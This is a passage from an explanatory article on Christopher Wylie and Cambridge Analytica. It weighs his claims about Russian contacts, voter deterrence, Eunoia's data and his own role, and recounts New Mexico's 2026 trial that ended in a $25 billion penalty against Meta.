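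The overspending had nothing to do with Facebook data from Kogan, and it does not establish whether AggregateIQ's advertisements decided the result. Leave won by about 1.27 million votes, and nobody has shown how many people changed their minds or turned out to vote because of the advertisements.

### Russian access and contacts

In his statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Wylie described several connections with Russia. Kogan was working on Russian state-funded research in St Petersburg while he collected data for SCL. In spring 2014 the firm discussed its American data and its experience of rumour campaigns with executives of Lukoil, a large Russian oil company. Nix emailed Wylie that he was passing Lukoil's chief executive a paper Wylie had written about the American project. SCL and Lukoil told the New York Times that the talks were not political and that Lukoil never became a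 client.

Wylie inferred from these contacts that Russian intelligence might have learned about the Facebook data and could have reached it through Kogan's computers, with or without Kogan's knowledge. He said explicitly that he was alleging only that the firm's recklessness had created a serious risk, not that anyone there, including Nix and Kogan, had knowingly colluded with Russian agencies. His summary of the same evidence is less careful. It lists the firm's use of "Russian researchers to gather its data", although the only researcher he names as collecting the data is Kogan, an American citizen then employed at the University of Cambridge.

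Denham received reports that someone in Russia might have accessed data linked to the investigation. This was outside her remit, so she passed the details to Britain's National Crime Agency. She found no additional evidence of Russian involvement in the material from SCL's servers, and the earlier reports remain neither confirmed nor withdrawn.

Wylie also said that some of the firm's contractors had worked in Ukraine with suspected Russian intelligence agents. He did not name the contractors, but the description fits Sam Patten, an American consultant who worked for the firm in 2014 and was a business partner of Konstantin Kilimnik. In August 2020 the US Senate Intelligence Committee concluded, in the final volume of its report on Russian interference, that Kilimnik was a Russian intelligence officer, which he has denied. The committee's finding makes Wylie's claim about contractors more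 credible, but it is not evidence that Facebook data reached Russia.

### Discouraging Black Americans from voting

Wylie told senators that the firm offered "voter disengagement" as a service in the United States, and that he understood this to mean discouraging Black Americans from voting. He said he had taken no part in this. He also described a video the firm made for an election in another country. It showed people being burned and mutilated, and he said it was meant to frighten voters into staying at home. He had watched the video, but he left the firm before it was used.

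The Insolvency Service, a British government agency that can bar people from running companies, supported part of this. In September 2020 Nix accepted a seven-year ban. According to the agency, SCL Elections had offered potential clients unethical services, including voter disengagement campaigns. Nix did not contest this for the purposes of the ban, but said he had admitted no wrongdoing.

A few days later, Channel 4 News reported on a leaked database from Trump's 2016 campaign, covering almost 200 million Americans. In 16 contested states, the campaign had sorted voters into eight groups, one labelled "Deterrence". The campaign's chief data scientist had publicly described this group as people the campaign hoped would not vote. The group included 3.5 million Black Americans. In Georgia, Black people made up 32% of the voters but 61% of the group.

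The label alone doesn't prove that the campaign tried to keep these people at home, because campaigns also need to know which voters not to remind about the election. Channel 4 News also had a Cambridge Analytica document about showing Black voters in Georgia a video that attacked Hillary Clinton for her 1996 remark about "superpredators". The campaign spent $55,000 on the video in that state. Trump's campaign called the report fake news, and Parscale had said in 2018 that he was almost certain the campaign had not targeted African Americans.

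Together, the documents make it likely that the campaign aimed discouraging messages at some Black voters and that Cambridge Analytica knew about it. No one knows how many people stayed home as a result. According to the US Census Bureau, Black turnout fell from 66.6% in 2012 to 59.6% in 2016, but Obama's no longer being on the ballot could explain much of the fall.

### New Mexico's case against Facebook

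The allegation about turnout came up again in September 2026, when New Mexico took Meta, Facebook's parent company, to trial in Santa Fe. The Business Journal (2026) reported that the state's lawyer, Randi McGinn, told jurors Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to target Democrats with messages such as "Hillary's got it, you don't need to vote". The state estimated that the firm's data collection had exposed about 350,000 New Mexicans. Meta's lawyer replied that much of the evidence was out of date and that the company had since investigated and banned suspicious apps.

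New Mexico was almost alone in going to court. In August, Meta had agreed to pay about $459 million to 46 other states and two territories over Cambridge Analytica, as part of a $17 billion settlement about harm to children. Kint (2026) pointed out in *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement* that these states had also given up claims based on facts they did not yet know. Kint runs a trade association for publishers, which have their own disputes with Meta, but the settlement's wording supports this point.

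Much of the trial concerned what Facebook did after March 2018. According to Law360's *Post-Cambridge Analytica Investigation Unserious, Jury Told*, a former employee testified that executives' anger about the cost, and pressure to finish, had weakened the company's investigation of other apps. Law360's *Insider Critiques Of Meta Came From Ignorance, Jury Told* reports that a Meta vice president rejected similar criticism from Sheryl Sandberg, the company's former chief operating officer, and from its own law firm, attributing it to a lack of understanding. The jury also watched recorded testimony from Sandberg and Zuckerberg. Neither The Business Journal's report nor the account of the trial in *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta* (Hendrix, 2026) mentions any evidence from Wylie.

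On 25 September the jury found 26 of 29 public statements by Facebook and its executives wilfully deceptive. Nine of the 26 were about the company's response to Cambridge Analytica, and others concerned subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. As Hendrix explained, jurors counted violations by the size of each statement's likely audience in New Mexico:

- 11 statements in major news outlets × 2,100,000 people = 23,100,000
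- 15 statements through the company's own channels × 1,386,648 people = 20,799,720
- total = 43,899,720 violations

State law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, or about $219 billion in total. On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew reduced this to $25 billion, or roughly $570 per violation. Knauth and Novak Jones (2026) reported in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* that the state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, while Meta had argued for at most $3.45 billion. Interest runs at 15% a year until Meta pays, according to The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026), and the judge has yet to decide whether to order changes to Meta's conduct.

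Meta told ABC News that it would appeal (*Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion*, 2026). Legal experts interviewed by Knauth and Novak Jones thought the counting method was the weakest part of the judgment, because the state did not have to prove that any particular person had seen a statement or relied on it. One of them, the law professor Eric Goldman, asked how many times the same company could dupe a single person.

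The verdict supports Wylie's complaint that Facebook misled the public about the scandal, but it doesn't bear on his claims about how powerful the profiles were. Jurors had to decide whether Facebook's statements were deceptive, which didn't require deciding whether any advertisement had influenced a voter. Briant made this distinction in *Meta's $25B Fine Left Out Accountability for Harm* (Byline Times, 2026), arguing that Meta had largely escaped accountability for the political use of the data. Briant is not a detached observer. In *$25 BILLION CAMBRIDGE ANALYTICA VERDICT* (2026), on her newsletter Maven of Persuasion, she wrote that her research had played a significant role in exposing the scandal, and welcomed the penalty as "genuinely punitive".

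## What was Wylie's own part, and how has he answered for it?

Wylie helped build the operation he exposed. After leaving SCL, he held a copy of the Facebook data and offered similar services to political campaigns, and his critics have used all of this against him. In April 2018 he answered them point by point in *Supplementary written evidence submitted by Chris Wylie*, which he sent to the DCMS Committee. One charge he listed there, that he was only a part-time contractor for a few months, is hard to reconcile with another, that he managed the GSR project and was therefore responsible for it.

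### Research director or intern?

The evidence that he was junior comes mainly from Malins's report, which Cambridge Analytica commissioned and published on its website on 2 May 2018, the day it announced its closure. In its press release, Cambridge Analytica (2018) said Malins had concluded that the allegations against it were not "borne out by the facts". Malins said he had full access to staff and documents, and that his findings reflected the staff's amazement at the press coverage. But several senior people from 2014 had left to join Wylie, so the staff of 2018 were not the best witnesses to that period. Malins did support Wylie on the most important point by accepting, according to TheNewsGuru's *Cambridge Analytica*, that the firm had received Facebook data from GSR. He said the firm had since destroyed the data, though traces might remain on SCL's servers.

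The contract that Malins found, for a part-time intern working up to 19 hours a week, is harder to dismiss. British student visas generally capped term-time work at 20 hours, so the contract may only show what SCL could offer a student. Wylie replied that he was a consultant with no set hours, like most of the early team, and that he worked only for SCL and Cambridge Analytica from February 2013 to November 2014. That start date conflicts with what he had told the same MPs a month before this reply, that he joined in June.

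Wylie gave Parliament scans of his business cards to prove his title, but they are weak evidence because a company can print any title it likes. His emails are stronger evidence. In 2013, well before any dispute, he wrote to Jeff Silvester that he had just become SCL's research director. Nix later thought a paper by Wylie was worth sending to the chief executive of Lukoil. Kogan had no reason to flatter Wylie, yet he described Wylie doing work that interns don't usually do. He told the DCMS Committee that Wylie represented SCL in their negotiations and, as he recalled, had suggested a budget of about $2 million.

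Wylie was therefore a senior figure in the data project, whatever his contract said. His larger claim to the DCMS Committee, that Cambridge Analytica owed its existence mainly to his work at SCL, is more doubtful. He did important work in bringing several of the contributors together, but the method came from Cambridge psychologists, the data from Kogan, the software from AggregateIQ and the money from Mercer.

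### His part in collecting the data

If Wylie was senior, he shares responsibility for what the project did. Kogan wrote that GSR relied "exclusively" on Wylie for legal compliance advice, believing him to be an expert on data law. Kogan also wrote that Wylie emailed him the app's terms of service in early June 2014. Those terms let GSR sell or license people's data for any purpose.

Wylie admits that he drafted a version of the terms after searching online for samples. He says it was up to Kogan to finalise them, because Kogan owned the app and never gave him access to it. Kogan was an experienced researcher who had used an earlier version of the app in studies approved by his university, so Kogan can't put the whole blame on Wylie's advice. But Wylie's position is awkward too, because he helped to write terms that he rejects elsewhere in his evidence as a defence for the firm. He argues,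 correctly, that app users could not consent on behalf of their friends.

He has similarly replied that Nix signed the contract, the company paid for the project, Kogan collected the data, and Cambridge Analytica was the "data controller", the legal term for whoever decides how personal data is used. These points concern legal liability more than his own conduct. About his conduct, he told the DCMS Committee that he was "incredibly remorseful" and should have known better. In September 2018 he told Time magazine that his "real failure" was not seeing how others might misuse his research.

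That explanation works for the Facebook project, whose uses he might not have foreseen, but less well for other things he says he learned while at SCL. He alleges that in late 2013 Nix offered Ghana's health minister a scheme to divert her ministry's money to her election campaign. He also says Nix told him the firm could hire hackers to obtain damaging material. In his statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee, he said he took no part in bribery or hacking, and that British and American authorities had told him he was not a target of their hacking investigations. He nevertheless kept working for the firm until the autumn of 2014.

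Wylie blames legal threats for his delay in reporting the firm. Those threats came after he left, so they help to explain his silence from 2015 onwards but not before. His original non-disclosure agreement may have deterred him earlier.

### Eunoia's copy of the data

Eunoia, Wylie's company, received more detailed data than SCL did, if Kogan is right. He described two very different deals:

| | SCL | Eunoia |
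|---|---|---|
| People covered | App users and friends in 11 states, later all 50 | Everyone in the data who gave a US location |
| Page likes | About 500 pages chosen by SCL, or 4% of each friend's likes | All of them |
| Personality scores | Yes | For some of the data |
| Who was friends with whom | Yes, in the second delivery | Yes |
| Given in return | About $800,000 in survey costs, then £230,000 | A promise of commercial datasets |

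Kogan's own evidence shows a smaller difference between Eunoia's data and SCL's than he claimed. He said Eunoia's copy differed partly because it included friendship links, but he had already written that SCL received them too. The FTC also found that in 2015 GSR gave SCL the data behind its model, which makes the difference smaller still. However, nobody has produced evidence that Eunoia received less than Kogan said.

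Wylie has never denied to Parliament that he had the data, but his descriptions of it vary. In March 2018 he told the DCMS Committee that it was the same data Cambridge Analytica had. In April he wrote that he had access to "a portion" of what Kogan collected. Five days before Wylie told MPs that he had once held the data and deleted it, BuzzFeed News reported his lawyer's assurance that Eunoia had no data. The two statements are compatible if the lawyer was talking only about 2018.

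Wylie and Kogan also disagree about how Wylie got it. Wylie says Kogan wanted to found an academic institute for computational social science, and that he agreed to help Kogan acquire more data for it even though he was leaving Cambridge Analytica. He says he broke off the relationship when he learned that Kogan was working with the firm again and discussing a commercial deal with Nix. Kogan told the DCMS Committee in April that this was "a fabrication". Kogan says that the two men agreed in the summer of 2014 to swap datasets, that Wylie never delivered his, and that GSR cancelled the contract in February or March 2015.

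Each man's evidence supports part of the other's story. Kogan confirmed that he had first wanted a non-profit institute called Mutual Science, and said Wylie advised him to set up a company as well. Wylie wrote that he "did not transfer any data to GSR", which fits Kogan's complaint. He also told MPs in March that he deleted the data after Kogan sent a message saying that "they did not want me to use it". That suggests he stopped because Kogan had withdrawn the data, rather than on principle. He already knew that Kogan was collecting data for SCL under contract, because he had helped to arrange it, so at most the second and more lucrative deal in 2015 could have surprised him.

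On either account, the timing is uncomfortable for Wylie, because he agreed to work with Kogan on his own behalf in 2014, in the same months that SCL was paying for the data and he was still finishing his work at SCL.

Wylie says he deleted the data in 2015 and never sold it or used it for a client. The certificate he gave Facebook in 2016 supports this, but it is only his own statement, and Cambridge Analytica gave Facebook a certificate too. He also cited a letter in which the Information Commissioner confirmed that he was not a subject of her investigation, and argued that she could not have written it if he had misused data. The letter is weaker evidence than that, because it showed only whom she was investigating in March 2018, before Kogan had given evidence to Parliament, and did not certify what Eunoia had done with its copy of the data.

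### The quarrel with SCL and the search for clients

Malins gave SCL's side of its dispute with Eunoia, which no court decided. He reported that SCL discovered on 21 May 2015 that Eunoia had approached at least one of SCL's American clients with a proposal for exactly the same services. SCL's lawyers then wrote to Wylie and his colleagues about suspected breaches of their agreements on intellectual property, competition, and the poaching of clients and staff. Wylie says that SCL harassed him and that he had no wish to compete for its business. He says he agreed not to solicit its "alt-right clients" or use its datasets because he had no plans to do either.

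Eunoia's earlier approach to the Trump camp makes his explanation harder to accept. BuzzFeed News reported in March 2018 that two of Wylie's colleagues, Tadas Jucikas and Mark Gettleson, flew to New York around Easter 2015 to meet Corey Lewandowski, who became Trump's first campaign manager. They tried to win work for Eunoia on the coming campaign, reportedly with Wylie's blessing, but failed. Wylie did not mention this in his evidence in April 2018, when he wrote that after leaving SCL he had worked on "fashion projects and progressive campaigns". He did mention that Nix had met Lewandowski in the spring of 2015, as evidence of how early Cambridge Analytica had courted Trump.

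The approach to Vote Leave is better documented, because MPs questioned him about it. He met Dominic Cummings, the campaign's director, in November 2015, and Eunoia sent a written proposal in January 2016. Julian Knight, a Conservative member of the DCMS Committee, suggested that Wylie had offered to do in Britain what others had done with data in the United States. Wylie agreed this was fair. He added that he had no British data, that the proposal was for a pilot covering far fewer than a million people, and that he doubted the campaign had time for anything larger. Kogan's app had taken a whole summer to collect its data, and Vote Leave did not even have the electoral register yet.

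Cummings turned him down, suggesting that they talk again if the referendum was delayed until 2017. After Wylie accused Vote Leave of cheating, Cummings called him a "fantasist charlatan". Knight suggested that Wylie was "a failed Alexander Nix" and asked whether the rejection had given him a grudge. Wylie said he had written the proposal as a favour, mostly from material he already had, and had not spent a year and a half on a vendetta over a small pilot. The grudge theory is weak, because Wylie had supported leaving the European Union and had himself introduced two of BeLeave's young volunteers to Vote Leave. He said his anger at how the campaign had treated them was partly why he spoke out. Cummings was defending his own campaign, which the Electoral Commission later fined.

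Eunoia did find a client in Canada, the Liberal Caucus Research Bureau, which serves the Liberal Party's members of parliament. CBC reported that Eunoia pitched to the Liberals in November 2015 and won a contract worth 100,000 Canadian dollars the following January. The work was a short pilot, and the bureau did not renew it. According to Private Eye, Gettleson also said that the company had pitched to the Remain campaign before it pitched to Leave.

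These pitches look like the work of a small consultancy that would take almost any client, not of a man who had just given up political targeting on principle. They undermine the impression that Wylie left SCL because he had already recognised the danger. They don't disprove his stated motive, since he has always said that the 2016 American election changed his mind, and the pitches all came earlier. When Knight asked how his remorse fitted with the Vote Leave proposal, Wylie answered that he objected to what Cambridge Analytica had done, but not to targeting itself, provided that people consent and know why they are seeing a message.

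None of this alters the documents he released or the evidence the ICO later found independently on the firm's servers. Wylie's record matters much more where he is the only source, as with Bannon's intentions or private conversations with Nix.

### Mindf*ck and its proposals

Wylie told the story at length in Mindf*ck, published in October 2019. He argues that SCL took psychological warfare methods developed for use abroad and turned them on American voters, and that the design of social media made this easy. In his view, closing one company solved little, because Facebook and its competitors still sold advertisers access to people's attention and kept the data that made targeting possible.

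In his book, Wylie says that in the summer of 2014 Cambridge Analytica created Facebook pages that looked like local right-wing groups, under names such as "Smith County Patriots", and used them to post material that would make members angrier. Once a group was large enough, the firm would invite its members to meet at a small café or bar, where a few dozen people would feel like a crowd. Strangers who had read the same stories alone could then confirm one another's suspicions. Wylie did not mention these groups in his March 2018 evidence to MPs or in his written Senate statement. If his account is accurate, the firm was already testing on Americans the kind of manipulation he later illustrated to MPs with a hypothetical rumour about Texas. It would also mean that he bears more responsibility than his earlier evidence suggested, because he was still working there.

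Solomons reviewed the book favourably in *The Diary of a Data Miner* and thought it described the firm's data mining "unflinchingly". He enjoyed details such as the security check of Wylie's flat that identified the television as a possible listening device, and noted Wylie's willingness to advise policymakers.

That advice comes at the end of the book, where Wylie proposes a "building code" for the internet that would require companies to test a product for potential abuse before releasing it. He had already outlined the idea to the Senate Judiciary Committee, where he called for expert safety authorities for technology. He wrote that a builder can't post terms and conditions on the wall in place of fire exits, so a platform should not be able to excuse an unsafe design by pointing to what its users agreed to. He had written a draft of Kogan's terms himself and knew how little such agreements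 protect people. A test of this kind might well have caught the feature that let apps collect data on users' friends, because the design was dangerous whatever Kogan intended.

Paul-Olivier Dehaye had questioned this reasoning when the two men testified together to the DCMS Committee. Wylie compared data to electricity, which is dangerous but which people use safely because of rules on wiring. Dehaye replied that an electrocution is immediate and obvious, so standards soon change, whereas the harm from a data leak is hard to see and harder to measure. Building codes cover some slow, hidden dangers, such as asbestos, but only after someone has established the harm. Nobody has yet measured the harm from political profiling well. A regulator could require companies to limit what they collect without such measurements, but it would struggle to decide how much persuasion is unsafe.

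Wylie also wants software engineers to have a binding professional code, like those for doctors and architects, so that they would have a duty and a reason to refuse harmful work. The Facebook project is a good argument for such a code. Kogan's academic studies had to pass his university's ethics committees, but he did the work for SCL through a private company. A code that applied to the person instead of the employer would still have applied to him there, and might have covered Wylie too.

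### Later work and views

Wylie again called for stricter rules on social media and online advertising, and a code of ethics for data scientists, at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, in November 2018. The next month he joined the clothing retailer H&M as a research consultant, and he later became its head of insight and emerging technologies. The job is consistent with his earlier statement to MPs that data could serve legitimate purposes.

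Wylie's concerns also extended beyond elections. In his 2018 Senate statement he asked what would happen when algorithms in homes and appliances started to decide what people could eat, see or experience, and argued that nobody could realistically opt out of digital life. In 2025 he and the journalist Isobel Cockerell presented Captured, an audio series about the power of AI companies, made with the online magazine Coda Story. It covered both the hopes of technologists who expect AI to transform humanity and the experience of workers in Kenya who screen disturbing material for the industry.
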